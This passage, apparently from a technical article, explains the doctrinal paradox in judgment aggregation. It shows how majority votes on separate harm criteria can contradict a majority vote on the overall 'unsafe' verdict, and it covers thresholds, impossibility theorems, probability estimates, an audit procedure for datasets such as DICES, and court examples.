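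An auditor applying the test to the rule "unsafe if at least one of *m* criteria is met" will find two kinds of answers that break it. A rater can accept a criterion and still say "safe", which takes two propositions, or deny every criterion and still say "unsafe", which takes *m* + 1. The second set is minimal because dropping any one answer removes the contradiction. Without "unsafe", the remaining answers describe a clean item, and without one of the denials, the item could be unsafe on that criterion. With one criterion, the second set has two members, and majority voting cannot produce a contradiction. With two criteria it has three members, and with BeaverTails's 14 categories it has 15. In both of these larger cases, three raters are enough for majority voting to produce a contradiction.

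Links between criteria can shrink the set. If every item in the category "hate/threatening" must also count as "hate", then denying "hate" also denies "hate/threatening", so the large set no longer needs the narrower category. The link itself creates only a two-member contradiction, between "hate/threatening" and "not hate", so majority voting automatically satisfies it.

The way a project words its questions can matter as much as the rule. Suppose raters must choose exactly one of "mild", "moderate" and "severe", and the project takes a separate majority on each. If three raters each choose a different level, the majority rejects all three levels by two to one. If the questions are instead "at least mild?", "at least moderate?" and "severe?", they are linked only in pairs, since "severe" implies "at least moderate" and "at least moderate" implies "at least mild". Majority voting on these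 questions cannot produce a contradiction, and this remains true if the rule is "unsafe if at least moderate".

Endriss points out that the test is computationally very hard for an arbitrary collection of logical formulas. Labelling rules are usually much simpler. If a rule with fourteen yes-or-no criteria is too complicated to check by eye, software can quickly go through all 16,384 possible combinations of answers.

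The test assumes that every rater accepts the linking rule. If the raters vote on the rule too, as in the example of the sarcastic post, "hateful", "anything hateful is unsafe" and "safe" form a minimal inconsistent set of three.

### Asking for more than a majority

One way to prevent contradictions is to accept a proposition only if more than a bare majority of raters supports it. Let *k* be the number of members in the largest minimal inconsistent set. Endriss and List both explain that a uniform threshold of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the raters is always enough. If a proposition passes this threshold, fewer than *n*/*k* of the *n* raters dissent from it. If all *k* members of a contradictory set passed, fewer than *n* raters in total would dissent, so at least one rater would have accepted every member of the set.

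| How the questions are linked | Largest minimal inconsistent set | Share of raters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe if and only if hateful | 2 | more than 1/2 |
| Severity levels in order, unsafe if at least moderate | 2 | more than 1/2 |
| Unsafe if either of 2 criteria is met | 3 | more than 2/3 |
| Unsafe only if both of 2 criteria are met | 3 | more than 2/3 |
| Unsafe if at least 2 of 3 criteria are met | 3 | more than 2/3 |
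| Unsafe if any of 14 criteria is met | 15 | more than 14/15 |

With two criteria and 30 raters, a proposition needs 21 votes, because 20 is exactly two thirds. With three raters, it needs all three. With 14 criteria, *k* is 15, so the threshold is just over 93%, or 94 votes from a panel of 100. A panel of 15 would have to be unanimous, because 14 votes can still produce a contradiction. If 14 raters each flag a different category and the last flags nothing, 14 raters call the item unsafe even though each category is also denied by 14 raters.

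The drawback is that many questions get no answer. In the original three-rater table, no proposition has three supporters, so the group has no view on whether the reply is hateful, dangerous or unsafe. A developer who trains only on the decided items would lose the very items on which people disagree. List describes the same danger in political bodies that rely on broad consensus, where a small minority can block a judgment either way.

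A stranger gap can appear even when the votes on each category are nearly unanimous. Suppose 100 raters judge an item under the 14-category rule, and a different pair of raters flags each category. Then 98 raters deny each category, which is above the threshold of 94. But 28 raters call the item unsafe and 72 call it safe, so neither verdict passes. The group has rejected every category but can't call the item safe. Its judgments are consistent but not deductively closed, which means that it doesn't accept everything that follows from what it has accepted.

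Requiring deductive closure brings back a milder form of the impossibility. List reports that for many agendas the only remaining rules are oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what every member of some fixed subgroup accepts. If the subgroup contains all the raters, any disagreement on a question leaves it open.

### Deciding each criterion from its own votes

A developer who needs an answer for every item has to give up another requirement. Systematicity combines two requirements, independence and neutrality. Independence means that the group decides each proposition only from the votes on that proposition. Neutrality means that the group uses the same standard for every proposition. Neutrality is easy to relax, since a project may reasonably require fewer votes for "dangerous" than for "not dangerous".

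Independence has more practical appeal because it lets one team settle the hate labels without seeing the danger labels, and it also protects against misreporting. List cites a proof that an aggregation rule is independent and monotonic if and only if raters can never get a group answer they consider better on a proposition by voting dishonestly. A rule is monotonic if extra support for an accepted proposition never causes it to be rejected. Premise-based aggregation is not independent, since its verdict depends on the votes on the criteria.

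Much of the later theory studies which rules remain possible if the group decides every proposition, including the verdict, from the votes on that proposition. Dropping anonymity while keeping systematicity leads to a dictatorship, a rule that always copies one fixed rater. Nehring and Puppe showed that this holds for monotonic rules whenever the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set of three or more members. Dietrich and List found in 2007 that without monotonicity, the only possible rules for most such agendas, including the one with hate and danger, are dictatorships and "inverse dictatorships", which always give the opposite of one rater's answers.

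The proof for monotonic rules shows how decision power narrows to one person. Call a group of raters "winning" if a proposition passes when only they accept it. Under systematicity, the same groups win on every proposition. Suppose there are two winning groups, and the raters in both flag nothing, those only in the first flag danger, and everyone else flags hate. Everyone in the first group supports "not hateful", so it passes. Everyone in the second group, perhaps with others, supports "not dangerous", so it passes too. The collective verdict must then be "safe". Only the raters in both groups voted for "safe", so they also form a winning group.

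Repeating the argument shows that the overlap of all the winning groups is itself a winning group, and therefore the smallest one. It contains at least one rater, because a proposition with no supporters can't pass. If it contained two or more, we could divide all the raters into two camps with part of the overlap in each. Completeness means that one of the camps wins, so the part of the overlap in that camp would also be a winning group. But no winning group can be smaller than the overlap. The overlap is therefore a single rater, whose judgment decides every proposition.

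With independence alone, the outcome depends more on the agenda's structure. Dokow and Holzman showed that if rules must also respect unanimous judgments, dictatorship is unavoidable exactly when the agenda is "totally blocked" and "even-number-negatable". An agenda is totally blocked if a chain of implications leads from any proposition to any other, where each step may use further propositions from the agenda as background assumptions. It is even-number-negatable if we can make one of its minimal inconsistent sets consistent by negating an even number of that set's members.

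The rule "unsafe if hateful or dangerous" meets the second condition but not the first. It meets the second because negating both denials in the inconsistent set "not hateful, not dangerous, unsafe" gives "hateful, dangerous, unsafe", which is consistent. It fails the first because the chains run only one way. If a reply is unsafe, "not hateful" implies "dangerous", so a chain can lead from a denial to a flag, but no chain leads from a flag back to a denial. Non-dictatorial aggregation rules are therefore possible, provided they treat flags and denials differently.

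### Flag it if anyone does

Nehring and Puppe (2007), in *Consistent Judgement Aggregation*, identified which aggregation rules always give consistent results when a linking rule determines one or more verdicts from a list of criteria. They require the aggregation rule to be independent and monotonic, and every consistent judgment set to be a possible result. If the linking rule is a plain "and" or a plain "or", the only aggregation rules that qualify are oligarchies with a default answer. Under "unsafe if hateful or dangerous", the default is "hateful, dangerous, unsafe", and the result includes each of these judgments unless every oligarch rejects it. An oligarchy of one is a dictatorship. If every rater is an oligarch, the aggregation rule is anonymous and amounts to "flag if any rater flags".

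We can derive this rule from Endriss's result that any anonymous, independent and monotonic way of aggregating judgments must set a threshold for each proposition. Let *a* be the number of raters needed to establish "hateful", *b* the number for "dangerous" and *c* the number for "unsafe", each between 1 and *n*. If a threshold isn't met, the group accepts the opposite, so every question gets an answer.

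Suppose first that exactly *a* raters flag hate and nobody flags danger. "Hateful" passes, so "unsafe" must pass too. "Unsafe" has only those *a* votes, so *c* can't be greater than *a*. By the same argument, *c* can't be greater than *b*.

Suppose that *a* − 1 raters flag only hate, *b* − 1 others flag only danger, and the rest flag nothing. Both criteria fall one vote short, so "unsafe" must fail too. This means its total of (*a* − 1) + (*b* − 1) votes is at most *c* − 1. (If there aren't enough raters to fill both groups, we can make the groups smaller until they cover the panel. Everyone then says "unsafe" while both criteria fail, which is a contradiction whatever *c* is.) But *a* − 1 and *b* − 1 are each at least *c* − 1, so 2(*c* − 1) is at most *c* − 1. This is possible only if *c* equals 1, and then *a* and *b* must also equal 1.

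Under this rule, the reply in the three-rater table counts as hateful because of Rater A, dangerous because of Rater B, and unsafe because of either, which is consistent. The obvious drawback is that one careless rater can flag anything. When all the criteria must hold, as in the rule that a threat must be both credible and aimed at a real person, the opposite rule is consistent, and the group accepts a criterion or an "unsafe" verdict only if every rater does.

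Nehring and Puppe also found that when a single verdict depends on all the criteria, an oligarchy can work only if exactly one combination of answers on the criteria leads to "safe", or exactly one leads to "unsafe". BeaverTails meets this condition because an item is safe only if the answer is no in all 14 categories. A rule that combines "or" with "and" typically doesn't. An example is "unsafe if the post is hateful, or if it contains a threat that is both credible and aimed at a real person". If one rater finds the threat credible but not aimed at a real person, and another finds it aimed at a real person but not credible, both say "safe". Under "flag if any rater flags", the group then finds the threat both credible and aimed at a real person, but still says "safe". Only a dictatorship works for a rule of this kind, or for "at least two of three criteria".

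Adding another verdict can do equal damage. Suppose a project labels a reply "unsafe" if it is hateful or dangerous and "severe" if it is both. Each verdict on its own permits an oligarchy, but "unsafe" requires a default of "yes" on the criteria and "severe" requires a default of "no", so together they permit only a dictatorship. A developer who plans to put every column to a vote should therefore run the check again whenever someone adds a derived label.

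### Tolerating a few contradictions

These theorems require consistency on every possible profile, including ones that no panel of raters is likely to produce. A developer might accept a contradiction on one item in ten thousand if that allowed a more democratic rule. Several mathematicians have studied whether such a tradeoff is possible, with mostly discouraging results.

In *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, Ilan Nehama relaxed both requirements, so that the aggregation rule only has to be consistent, and to decide each proposition separately, on most profiles. For two criteria joined by "and", Nehama proved that a rule that fails on a small enough fraction of profiles must nearly always agree with an oligarchy or nearly always answer no on one of the criteria. (Exchanging yes and no gives the corresponding result for "or".) If "nearly always" means on all but a fraction *ε* of profiles,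 the permitted failure rate for *n* raters is a constant times *ε*⁴/*n*². Doubling the number of raters cuts this rate to a quarter, so the theorem is weaker for larger panels.

Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, removed this dependence. They showed that for any desired closeness, there is a contradiction rate, the same for panels of every size, below which a voting rule must be that close to an oligarchy or to a constant answer. Majority voting is close to neither when votes are evenly split, so under their assumptions adding raters can't drive its contradiction rate to zero.

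Both theorems assume that each rater picks a judgment set independently and that every consistent set is equally likely. Nehama calls this assumption, known as impartial culture, "certainly unrealistic". For harm labels, it would mean that raters decide on each criterion, such as hate or danger, by tossing a coin. With 14 criteria, such a rater would find an item safe only once in 16,384 times.

Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, replaced the coin tosses with any distribution that gives every consistent judgment set some chance of occurring, and allowed any linking rule for yes-or-no questions. They proved that if an aggregation rule decides each column separately and is nearly always consistent, it must be close to a rule that is always consistent. The general proof relates the rate of inconsistency to the distance between the two rules through a tower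 of repeated exponentials, so it gives no usable figure for how close they are on a real panel.

Always-consistent rules include those that give the same answer whatever the raters say, and majority voting can come close to being one. Suppose each rater has a 10% chance of flagging hate and a 10% chance of flagging danger. On average, at most 20% of raters will then call a reply unsafe, so a large panel will almost never have a majority for any flag. Majority voting will almost never produce a contradiction here because the result is almost always "no" on every question.

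Even this more general theorem assumes that raters draw their answers independently from one common distribution. That assumption fails across a whole dataset, because raters read the same text and a blatant threat will push most of them toward the same answer. A separate distribution for each item is more natural. If everyone agrees that an item is hateful, there will be no contradiction. But if 30% of a large pool of raters would flag only hate, 30% only danger and the rest nothing, almost any large panel will reject both criteria and still call the item unsafe. The number of contradictions in a dataset therefore depends largely on how many items split raters this way, which we can't learn from the theorems.

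Filmus (2026), in *Classification aggregation*, extended the approach from yes-or-no questions to sorting. Each person must sort objects into categories without leaving any category empty. The group then decides each object's category separately. Filmus proved that if the group's result nearly always fills every category, and no object nearly always gets the same category, then the group's rule is close to copying one person's classification, possibly with the category names switched around. The theorem assumes that people choose their classifications independently from one distribution, that every permitted classification is possible, and that the distribution treats all categories alike. It holds for any number of people, provided there are at least two categories, at least as many objects as categories, and not exactly two of each.

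Most harm datasets don't require every category to have an example, so this theorem applies to them only in special cases, such as a test set that must include each type of hazard. Another result in the same work is closer to a task developers face, in which raters build a taxonomy by saying, for each pair of items, whether the two show the same kind of harm. If A belongs with B and B with C, then A must belong with C. Filmus found that any rule that decides each pair separately and almost always satisfies this requirement must be close to an oligarchy, in which two items go together only if every oligarch puts them together. This theorem, too, assumes independent raters and a distribution that treats all the items alike, and it doesn't cover rules that nearly always keep some pair apart.

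### When raters differ only in strictness

Universal domain requires an aggregation rule to handle any combination of judgment sets, but raters may not disagree in every possible way. If their actual disagreements follow a pattern, majority voting may avoid contradictions even though the agenda fails the test.

Suppose we can order five raters from most lenient to strictest, so that each one flags everything the more lenient raters flag.

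| | Hateful | Dangerous | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (most lenient) | no | no | no |
| Rater 2 | no | no | no |
| Rater 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Rater 4 | yes | no | yes |
| Rater 5 (strictest) | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | no | yes |

The majority's answers are the same as Rater 3's. In every column, the raters who say yes are all on one side of those who say no, a pattern List calls unidimensional alignment. Any majority must therefore include the middle rater, Rater 3. Since Rater 3's answers are consistent, the majority's are too. With an even number of raters, the majority accepts whatever the two middle raters both accept, which is consistent but may leave some questions open.

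The original three raters can't be lined up like this. If the one who flagged nothing stands in the middle, the two who said "unsafe" are at opposite ends. If either of the others stands in the middle, that rater flagged a criterion that the raters on both sides did not.

Value restriction is a looser condition that doesn't need an ordering. It holds if every minimal inconsistent set with at least two members contains a pair of propositions that no rater accepts together. If every proposition in the set had majority support, the majorities for the two propositions in this pair would share at least one rater. That rater would have accepted both, which the condition rules out.

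With two criteria and the rule "unsafe if either is met", value restriction fails only if the panel includes someone who flags only hate, someone who flags only danger, and someone who flags nothing. If any of these three types is missing, the majority judgments can't be inconsistent, however many raters there are. With more criteria, an auditor can rule out a contradiction on an item if all the raters who said "unsafe" flagged at least one category in common, or if there are two categories such that every rater on the panel flagged at least one of them. Some items that meet neither condition will still have consistent majority judgments.

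Restricted disagreement also strengthens the case for majority voting over its rivals. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, proved that majority voting is the only aggregation rule that can be consistent on a given range of profiles while treating all raters alike and not favoring accepting a proposition over rejecting it. The range has to include the simple profiles in which raters answer only one question, and the agenda can't contain propositions that are always true or always false. The result doesn't cover the rule "flag if any rater flags", because that rule favors flags.

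Harm raters should fit the lenient-to-strict pattern when they notice the same thing in a text and differ only about how bad it has to be to count as harmful. A crude insult might strike some people as harmless, others as hateful, and the strictest as both hateful and likely to provoke violence. The pattern fails when raters are sensitive to different things. One may be quick to notice slurs and relaxed about medical advice, while a nurse on the same panel is the opposite. Dietrich and List make a similar point about politics, where someone can be left-wing on social questions and right-wing on economic ones. Because the verdict depends on all the criteria, a single order of raters has to work for every criterion and for the verdict. The raters in the three-rater table can be ordered by strictness about hate or by strictness about danger, but no single order works for both criteria and the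 verdict.

The evidence about actual raters is indirect. The raters in Oesterling and colleagues' study objected to different things in a chatbot's replies, which suggests that they differed in more than overall strictness. But the researchers didn't test for alignment, and they inferred each rater's rule from overall labels alone. List suggests that discussion can bring a group closer to a shared dimension, even if its members still disagree about their positions on it. Clearer instructions might do the same for raters who would otherwise be answering different questions. An auditor with complete judgment sets can check for alignment item by item, since majority voting needs only an order of raters that works for the item at hand. That order can change between items, so the strictest rater on one may be the most lenient on the next.

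## Measuring how often the contradiction occurs

The linking rule determines whether majority voting can produce a contradiction. How often it does depends on how many raters give each combination of answers, which an auditor must either assume or count. Theorists have mostly assumed the share of raters giving each combination, and their models show which features of real data matter.

### Three raters answering at random

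Under the rule "unsafe if hateful or dangerous", a rater can flag both criteria, only hate, only danger, or neither, so three raters can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. The contradiction occurs only when one rater flags only hate, one flags only danger and one flags nothing, as in the original harm table. Three people can fill those roles in six ways, so if all 64 profiles are equally likely, the contradiction occurs 6/64 of the time, or 9.4%.

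*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) calculates the frequency for panels of up to 1,501 people. The published version is *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List, 2005). The calculations are for a rule that requires both conditions, but they also apply to the harm rule if yes and no are swapped. The frequency rises from 9.4% with three raters to 21.6% with 11 and 24.9% with 31, then levels off at 25%. A large panel will almost certainly vote "unsafe" because three of the four answer patterns are "unsafe". The vote on each criterion is equally likely to go either way, so the panel rejects both criteria about one time in four.

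These figures depend on which outcomes we assume are equally likely. The 2005 article also considers a model in which every tally is equally likely, where a tally records only how many raters gave each pattern. Three raters can produce 20 tallies, and only one leads to the contradiction, so the frequency drops to 5%. As the number of raters grows, it approaches 12.5%. List used the first model mainly as a baseline. Small departures from it can move the frequency for large panels to 0% or 100%.

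### Why more raters may not help

Suppose that 30% of raters would flag an item as hateful, 30% would flag it as dangerous, and the two judgments are independent. Then 9% flag it as both, 21% as only hateful, 21% as only dangerous and 49% as neither, so 51% call it unsafe. A panel of three contradicts itself when one rater flags the item as only hateful, one as only dangerous and one as neither. The probability of this is 6 × 0.21 × 0.21 × 0.49, or 13%. With five raters, it is 22%.

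Hiring more raters makes the contradiction more likely here. A larger panel's shares tend to be closer to those of the whole pool, which usually makes a vote more reliable, but this pool is itself contradictory, since only 30% would flag each criterion and 51% would say "unsafe". List proved more generally that if fewer than half the pool would flag each criterion and more than half would say "unsafe", the probability of a contradiction approaches 1 as the panel grows. If any of these inequalities is reversed, the probability approaches 0.

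The probability of a contradiction can approach its limit very slowly as raters are added. In one of List's examples, which also has 51% saying "unsafe", the probability is 58% with 101 raters and 74% with 1,001. In the 30% case, a panel would need roughly 6,800 raters before a contradiction became 95% likely, because smaller panels can't reliably detect a lead of one percentage point. If List's example is changed so that 49% say "unsafe", the probability eventually falls to zero, but it is still 44% with 31 raters and 26% with 1,001. The two versions of the example give almost the same probability for panels of the size that developers actually hire.

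### Overlap between the criteria

Assuming independence was convenient, but it affects the results a good deal. The next table keeps the share of raters who flag each criterion at 30% and changes only the share who flag both.

| Share flagging both | Share saying "unsafe" | Contradiction with 3 raters | With 5 raters | With a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 21.6% | 35.6% | nearly always |
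| 9% (independent) | 51% | 13.0% | 21.9% | nearly always |
| 10% | 50% | 12.0% | 20.4% | half the time |
| 20% | 40% | 3.6% | 6.7% | almost never |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 0% | never |

When the same raters flag both criteria, fewer raters in total say "unsafe". If exactly the same raters flag hate and danger, the contradiction disappears. For very large panels, raising the overlap from 9% to just over 10% makes the contradiction go from nearly certain to nearly impossible. That overlap corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05 between the two judgments.

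The relevant correlation is between judgments of hate and danger among raters of the same item. Across a whole dataset, the two may be strongly correlated because some texts are both hateful and dangerous and others are neither. That doesn't tell us whether the raters who see hatred in a disputed text are also the ones who see danger in it.

Instructions to annotators can reduce the overlap. In *ECHO* (2025), a method for anticipating harms from AI systems, each annotator can choose at most two kinds of harm per scenario. If a project asked for only the main harm, no annotator could flag two criteria, as in the first row of the table. *ECHO* keeps every harm that at least half the annotators choose. If none reaches that level, it keeps the top-ranked harm or harms, so a scenario still gets a label when annotators choose different harms.

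Adding criteria also makes contradictions easier to produce. Suppose there are 14 criteria, as in BeaverTails, and each rater has an independent 5% chance of flagging each one. About 51% of raters will then flag at least one criterion and say "unsafe", although only about 5% will flag any given criterion. In a panel of three, the majority votes would contradict each other 42% of the time. Real raters are unlikely to scatter their flags so evenly, but the example shows that occasional stray flags on a long checklist can produce contradictions.

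### From one item to a whole dataset

A dataset's contradiction rate is the average of the rates for its items. With two criteria and three raters drawn at random from a large pool, an item's rate is at most 22%, which it reaches when the pool divides equally among "only hate", "only danger" and "neither". Most datasets should be well below that because many items are clear-cut. If one item in ten divides raters as in the 30% example and everyone agrees about the rest, the contradiction affects 1.3% of the dataset.

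List's main model also gives every rater the same chance of each answer pattern. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) let an imaginary adversary who wants a contradiction choose each person's chances from a permitted range. Each person's answers are then drawn independently. They proved that, under mild conditions, the highest probability of a contradiction the adversary can achieve follows one of four patterns as the panel grows: it is zero, falls exponentially, falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, or does not approach zero. The third pattern arises when the verdict just repeats or reverses one criterion, so that only a tied vote can produce a contradiction. For an ordinary rule with two or more criteria, the worst-case probability therefore either quickly becomes negligible or persists. It persists if the adversary can bring the average of the raters' chances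 into the contradictory region or to its edge.

*Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven, 2012) reports much lower figures from a model in which people can leave questions open and revise their views by averaging those close to their own. In this model, the chance that someone ends up with an inconsistent view is always below 2%, and it shrinks as the group or the number of questions grows. The model suits experts who receive feedback on one another's opinions. Harm raters usually work alone and a developer combines their answers, so List's model is closer to the labelling case. Still, the gap between the two results is a good reason not to quote a theoretical frequency as an estimate for a real dataset.

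### The DICES data

DICES, the dataset in which Oesterling and colleagues looked for raters' private rules, is detailed enough to count how often the contradiction occurs. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two collections of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable reply. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each conversation.

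| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Raters recruited | 123 | 173 |
| Raters removed for poor work | 19 | 13 |
| Raters per conversation | 123 (104 after removals) | 60–70 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
| Location of raters | US | US and India |

The questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and breaches of policy, such as promoting a brand. Raters answer each question "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the researchers derive each rater's overall verdict from these answers. The verdict is "unsafe" if any answer is "yes", "unsure" if there is no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if every answer is "no". *GRASP* (2023), a study of disagreement between groups of raters, also counted a conversation in DICES-350 as unsafe for a rater who gave any unsafe answer.

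In DICES-350, the 104 remaining raters gave 36,400 overall verdicts, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". These shares barely limit how often the contradiction could occur. A conversation can be contradictory only if more than half its raters say "unsafe", and there are enough "unsafe" verdicts for up to about 65% of the conversations to have such a majority. All of these conversations would be contradictory if the raters in each majority scattered their flags across the 16 questions, and none would be if they all flagged the same question.

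Aroyo and colleagues also compared the crowd with safety experts. For each conversation in DICES-350, one expert gave a label and a pool of five experts checked it. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of the conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%.

This disagreement is between two groups of people, whereas the doctrinal paradox is a disagreement between two ways of counting the same people's answers. The experts may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed or applied a stricter standard, and either could happen even if every crowd member gave identical answers. Conversely, the experts and the crowd could agree on every overall verdict while the crowd's votes on the separate questions contradicted many of those verdicts. Under the one-"yes" rule, switching from a vote on overall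 verdicts to votes on the separate questions can only turn "unsafe" labels into "safe" ones. If the crowd labels came from votes on overall verdicts, the switch could therefore enlarge the 30% category but not shrink it.

### How to audit a rater-level table

An auditor can do the following with DICES or any other table that keeps each rater's answers together.

1. **Prepare the answers.** Put each rater's answers about an item in one row and apply the linking rule to get that rater's verdict. If the raters also gave verdicts of their own, count how often these differ from the derived ones and keep both. Decide how to treat "unsure". In DICES, an auditor can run the count once with "unsure" as "no" and once with it as "yes", since "any criterion suffices" works with either coding.

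2. **Compute two labels for each item.** For the first, take a majority vote on the raters' verdicts. For the second, take a majority vote on each criterion and apply the rule to the results. List ties separately, because 104 raters can split 52 to 52.

3. **Count the items on which the labels differ.** Report them as a share of all items and also as a share of those that the verdict vote made "unsafe", since under "any criterion suffices" only these can change. If an item changes from "safe" to "unsafe", there is either a coding error or, if the raters gave the verdicts themselves, a rater who didn't follow the rule.

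4. **List the criteria involved.** For each contradictory item, record how many raters flagged each criterion and which combinations they chose. If the flags are split between two neighboring categories, such as "hate" and "harassment", the raters may be describing the same problem under different names. Flags scattered thinly over a dozen categories suggest careless clicking or an instruction that people read in different ways.

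5. **Repeat the count with smaller panels.** Draw three or five raters at random, compute both labels again, and repeat this many times. Aroyo and colleagues point out that their large number of ratings makes it possible to imitate the usual three to five raters per conversation.

With two criteria, the counting in steps 2 and 3 needs only four numbers per item. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) arranges a seven-member committee's answers in a two-by-two table, which shows a majority for each condition but not for both together. For harm labels, an item is contradictory if fewer than half the raters flag each criterion and fewer than half flag neither.

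The last step matters because large and small panels can give different answers. Suppose that of 104 raters, 30 flag only hate, 30 flag only danger and 44 flag nothing. The full panel is contradictory, since a majority of 60 raters say "unsafe" but no criterion has more than 30 flags. Of the 182,104 possible panels of three, 30 × 30 × 44 = 39,600 are contradictory, or 22%. If the split is instead 20, 20 and 64, the full panel consistently says "safe", but 14% of the panels of three are still contradictory. The full count shows only whether the whole pool's majority judgments contradict each other, so the smaller panels are needed to show how often a normal project would run into the problem.

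Software can check every possible panel of three, but there are about 92 million panels of five per item, so a random sample is more practical for those. In DICES-350, every rater judged every conversation, so an auditor can also apply one random panel to all 350 conversations, repeat this with other panels, and see how much the total varies. A developer who hires only one panel can't see this variation.

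The contradiction rate also depends on whether the auditor counts votes on broad categories or on narrower questions. DICES has combined ratings for harmful content, bias and policy violations as well as answers to the narrower questions. Any rater who flags a question also flags its category, so a category gets at least as many votes as any question within it. Voting on the five categories can therefore never produce more contradictions than voting on the 16 questions. A published rate is hard to interpret unless readers know which level the auditor used.

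If an auditor finds no contradictions in 350 randomly chosen conversations, the true rate in the population sampled could still be almost 1%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. The DICES conversations are deliberately provocative, so a rate measured on them wouldn't apply to everyday chatbot use.

### Counts from courts, and the gap for harm labels

Legal scholars have found real cases of the paradox. Cohen's *The Precedent-Based Voting Paradox* (2010) compared earlier lists and found up to twenty in US Supreme Court history. One of them, *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), has the same form as the harm table. A former coal company argued that a law requiring it to fund miners' health benefits was unconstitutional on either of two grounds.

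| | Violates the Takings Clause | Violates the Due Process Clause | Unconstitutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four justices | yes | no | yes |
| Justice Kennedy | no | yes | yes |
| Four dissenting justices | no | no | no |
| Yes votes, out of nine | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A majority rejected each ground, but the company won because the court voted on the outcome. Even this clear example required some interpretation, because the first four justices wrote that they did not need to decide the due process claim. Cohen counts them against it because they made their view plain in their opinion.

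Cohen adds eleven cases in which the justices seemed to face only one question but disagreed about whether to keep an earlier decision that governed it. In *Hein v. Freedom from Religion Foundation* (2007), seven of nine justices supported keeping the precedent and six thought it gave the taxpayers the right to sue, yet five ruled that the taxpayers had no such right. The precedent corresponds to the disputed rule about hateful posts in the sarcasm example, so an auditor can detect such contradictions only with the raters' own verdicts.

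Other estimates are much higher. *The Doctrinal Paradox & International Law* (Chilton and Tingley, 2012) quotes the legal scholar John Rogers, who wrote in 1996 that the choice of voting method may have changed the result "in well over one hundred cases", including twenty or thirty Supreme Court cases in which it certainly would have. The paper also describes two cases in which a justice switched sides to make the outcome match the votes on the issues. In one of them, *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas Co.* (1989), five justices answered yes to each of two questions, but only four answered yes to both, as the suit required. Justice White then voted, against his own reasoning, to allow the suit, so the final votes alone show no contradiction.

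These counts don't show how often a paradox occurs, because they don't include the number of cases in which one was possible. Judges also discuss their cases with one another and choose which issues to address, while raters fill in the same form separately, so even a proper rate for courts would be weak evidence of the rate among raters.

For large groups, List cites a study of three environmental proposals in a 1990 California referendum. Fewer than 6% of the sampled voters supported the winning result on all three. This is suggestive, but it was not an instance of the paradox because no rule linked the proposals to a further verdict.

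No one appears to have published a count of how often the contradiction occurs in harm, toxicity or content moderation labels. Liu and Xia blamed the shortage of empirical work on a lack of data, since judgment aggregation's traditional subjects, such as courts, decide rarely and often in private. That explanation doesn't fit harm labels well, because DICES includes each rater's answers, and other projects already collect similar data. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a dataset of harmful posts about US elections, three people labelled each post and the researchers took a majority vote in every category. Anyone with the three original sets of answers could work out each person's overall verdict using the rule "harmful if any category applies", then count how often the majority of those verdicts differs from the result of applying the same rule to the category majorities.

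The nearest existing measurement comes from Oesterling and colleagues, who counted texts that their model of a demographic group's judgments marked as unsafe but their model of the majority label did not. This measures how much of a group's view is lost in a vote on the verdict. It doesn't measure how often the contradiction occurs, because a group can be outvoted when there is no contradiction, and a panel drawn entirely from one group can still produce one.

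## Voting on the criteria or on the overall verdict

When the two ways of counting give different results for an item, a developer who needs a hard label has to choose one. The choice affects which reasons the developer can give for the label, whether the label can go against every rater, and how easily one rater can sway it.

### Both procedures on one table

Suppose five raters judge a chatbot's reply that mixes remarks about a religious group with advice on fasting. The rule is that a reply is unsafe if it is hateful, dangerous or false.

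| | Hateful | Dangerous | False | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Rater 4 | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rater 5 | no | no | no | no |
| Yes votes | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Premise-based aggregation starts with the columns:

1. For each criterion, count the raters who flagged it.
2. Accept the criterion if more than half of them did.
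3. Label the item "unsafe" if at least one criterion passed.

A criterion needs three votes here and none has more than two, so the label is "safe".

Conclusion-based aggregation starts with the rows:

1. For each rater, record "unsafe" if that rater flagged at least one criterion.
2. Count these verdicts.
3. Label the item "unsafe" if more than half of the raters said so.

Four of the five raters said "unsafe", so that is the label.

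Both procedures take a majority across raters and a maximum across criteria, but in opposite orders. Let *xᵢⱼ* be 1 if rater *i* flags criterion *j* and 0 otherwise, and let maj be 1 if more than half of a list of answers are 1 and 0 otherwise. The maximum is 1 if at least one criterion is flagged. The premise-based label is max*ⱼ* maj*ᵢ* *xᵢⱼ*, and the conclusion-based label is maj*ᵢ* max*ⱼ* *xᵢⱼ*.

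The procedures also leave different records, because a vote on the criteria gives the group's answer to every question and a vote on the verdict gives only one answer. In *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012) set aside voting on the verdict because it leaves the criteria unspecified. A project that wants only the verdict can save money by asking each rater one question, but it then won't know which rule each rater applied.

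### What a vote on the criteria is good for

A premise-based label always comes with reasons that support it. If the label is "unsafe", at least one criterion has majority support, and a moderator who removes a post can cite that criterion. If the label is "safe", each criterion has a majority against it. In the table, the group denies "hateful" by three to two, "dangerous" by four to one and "false" by three to two, which together imply "safe" under the linking rule.

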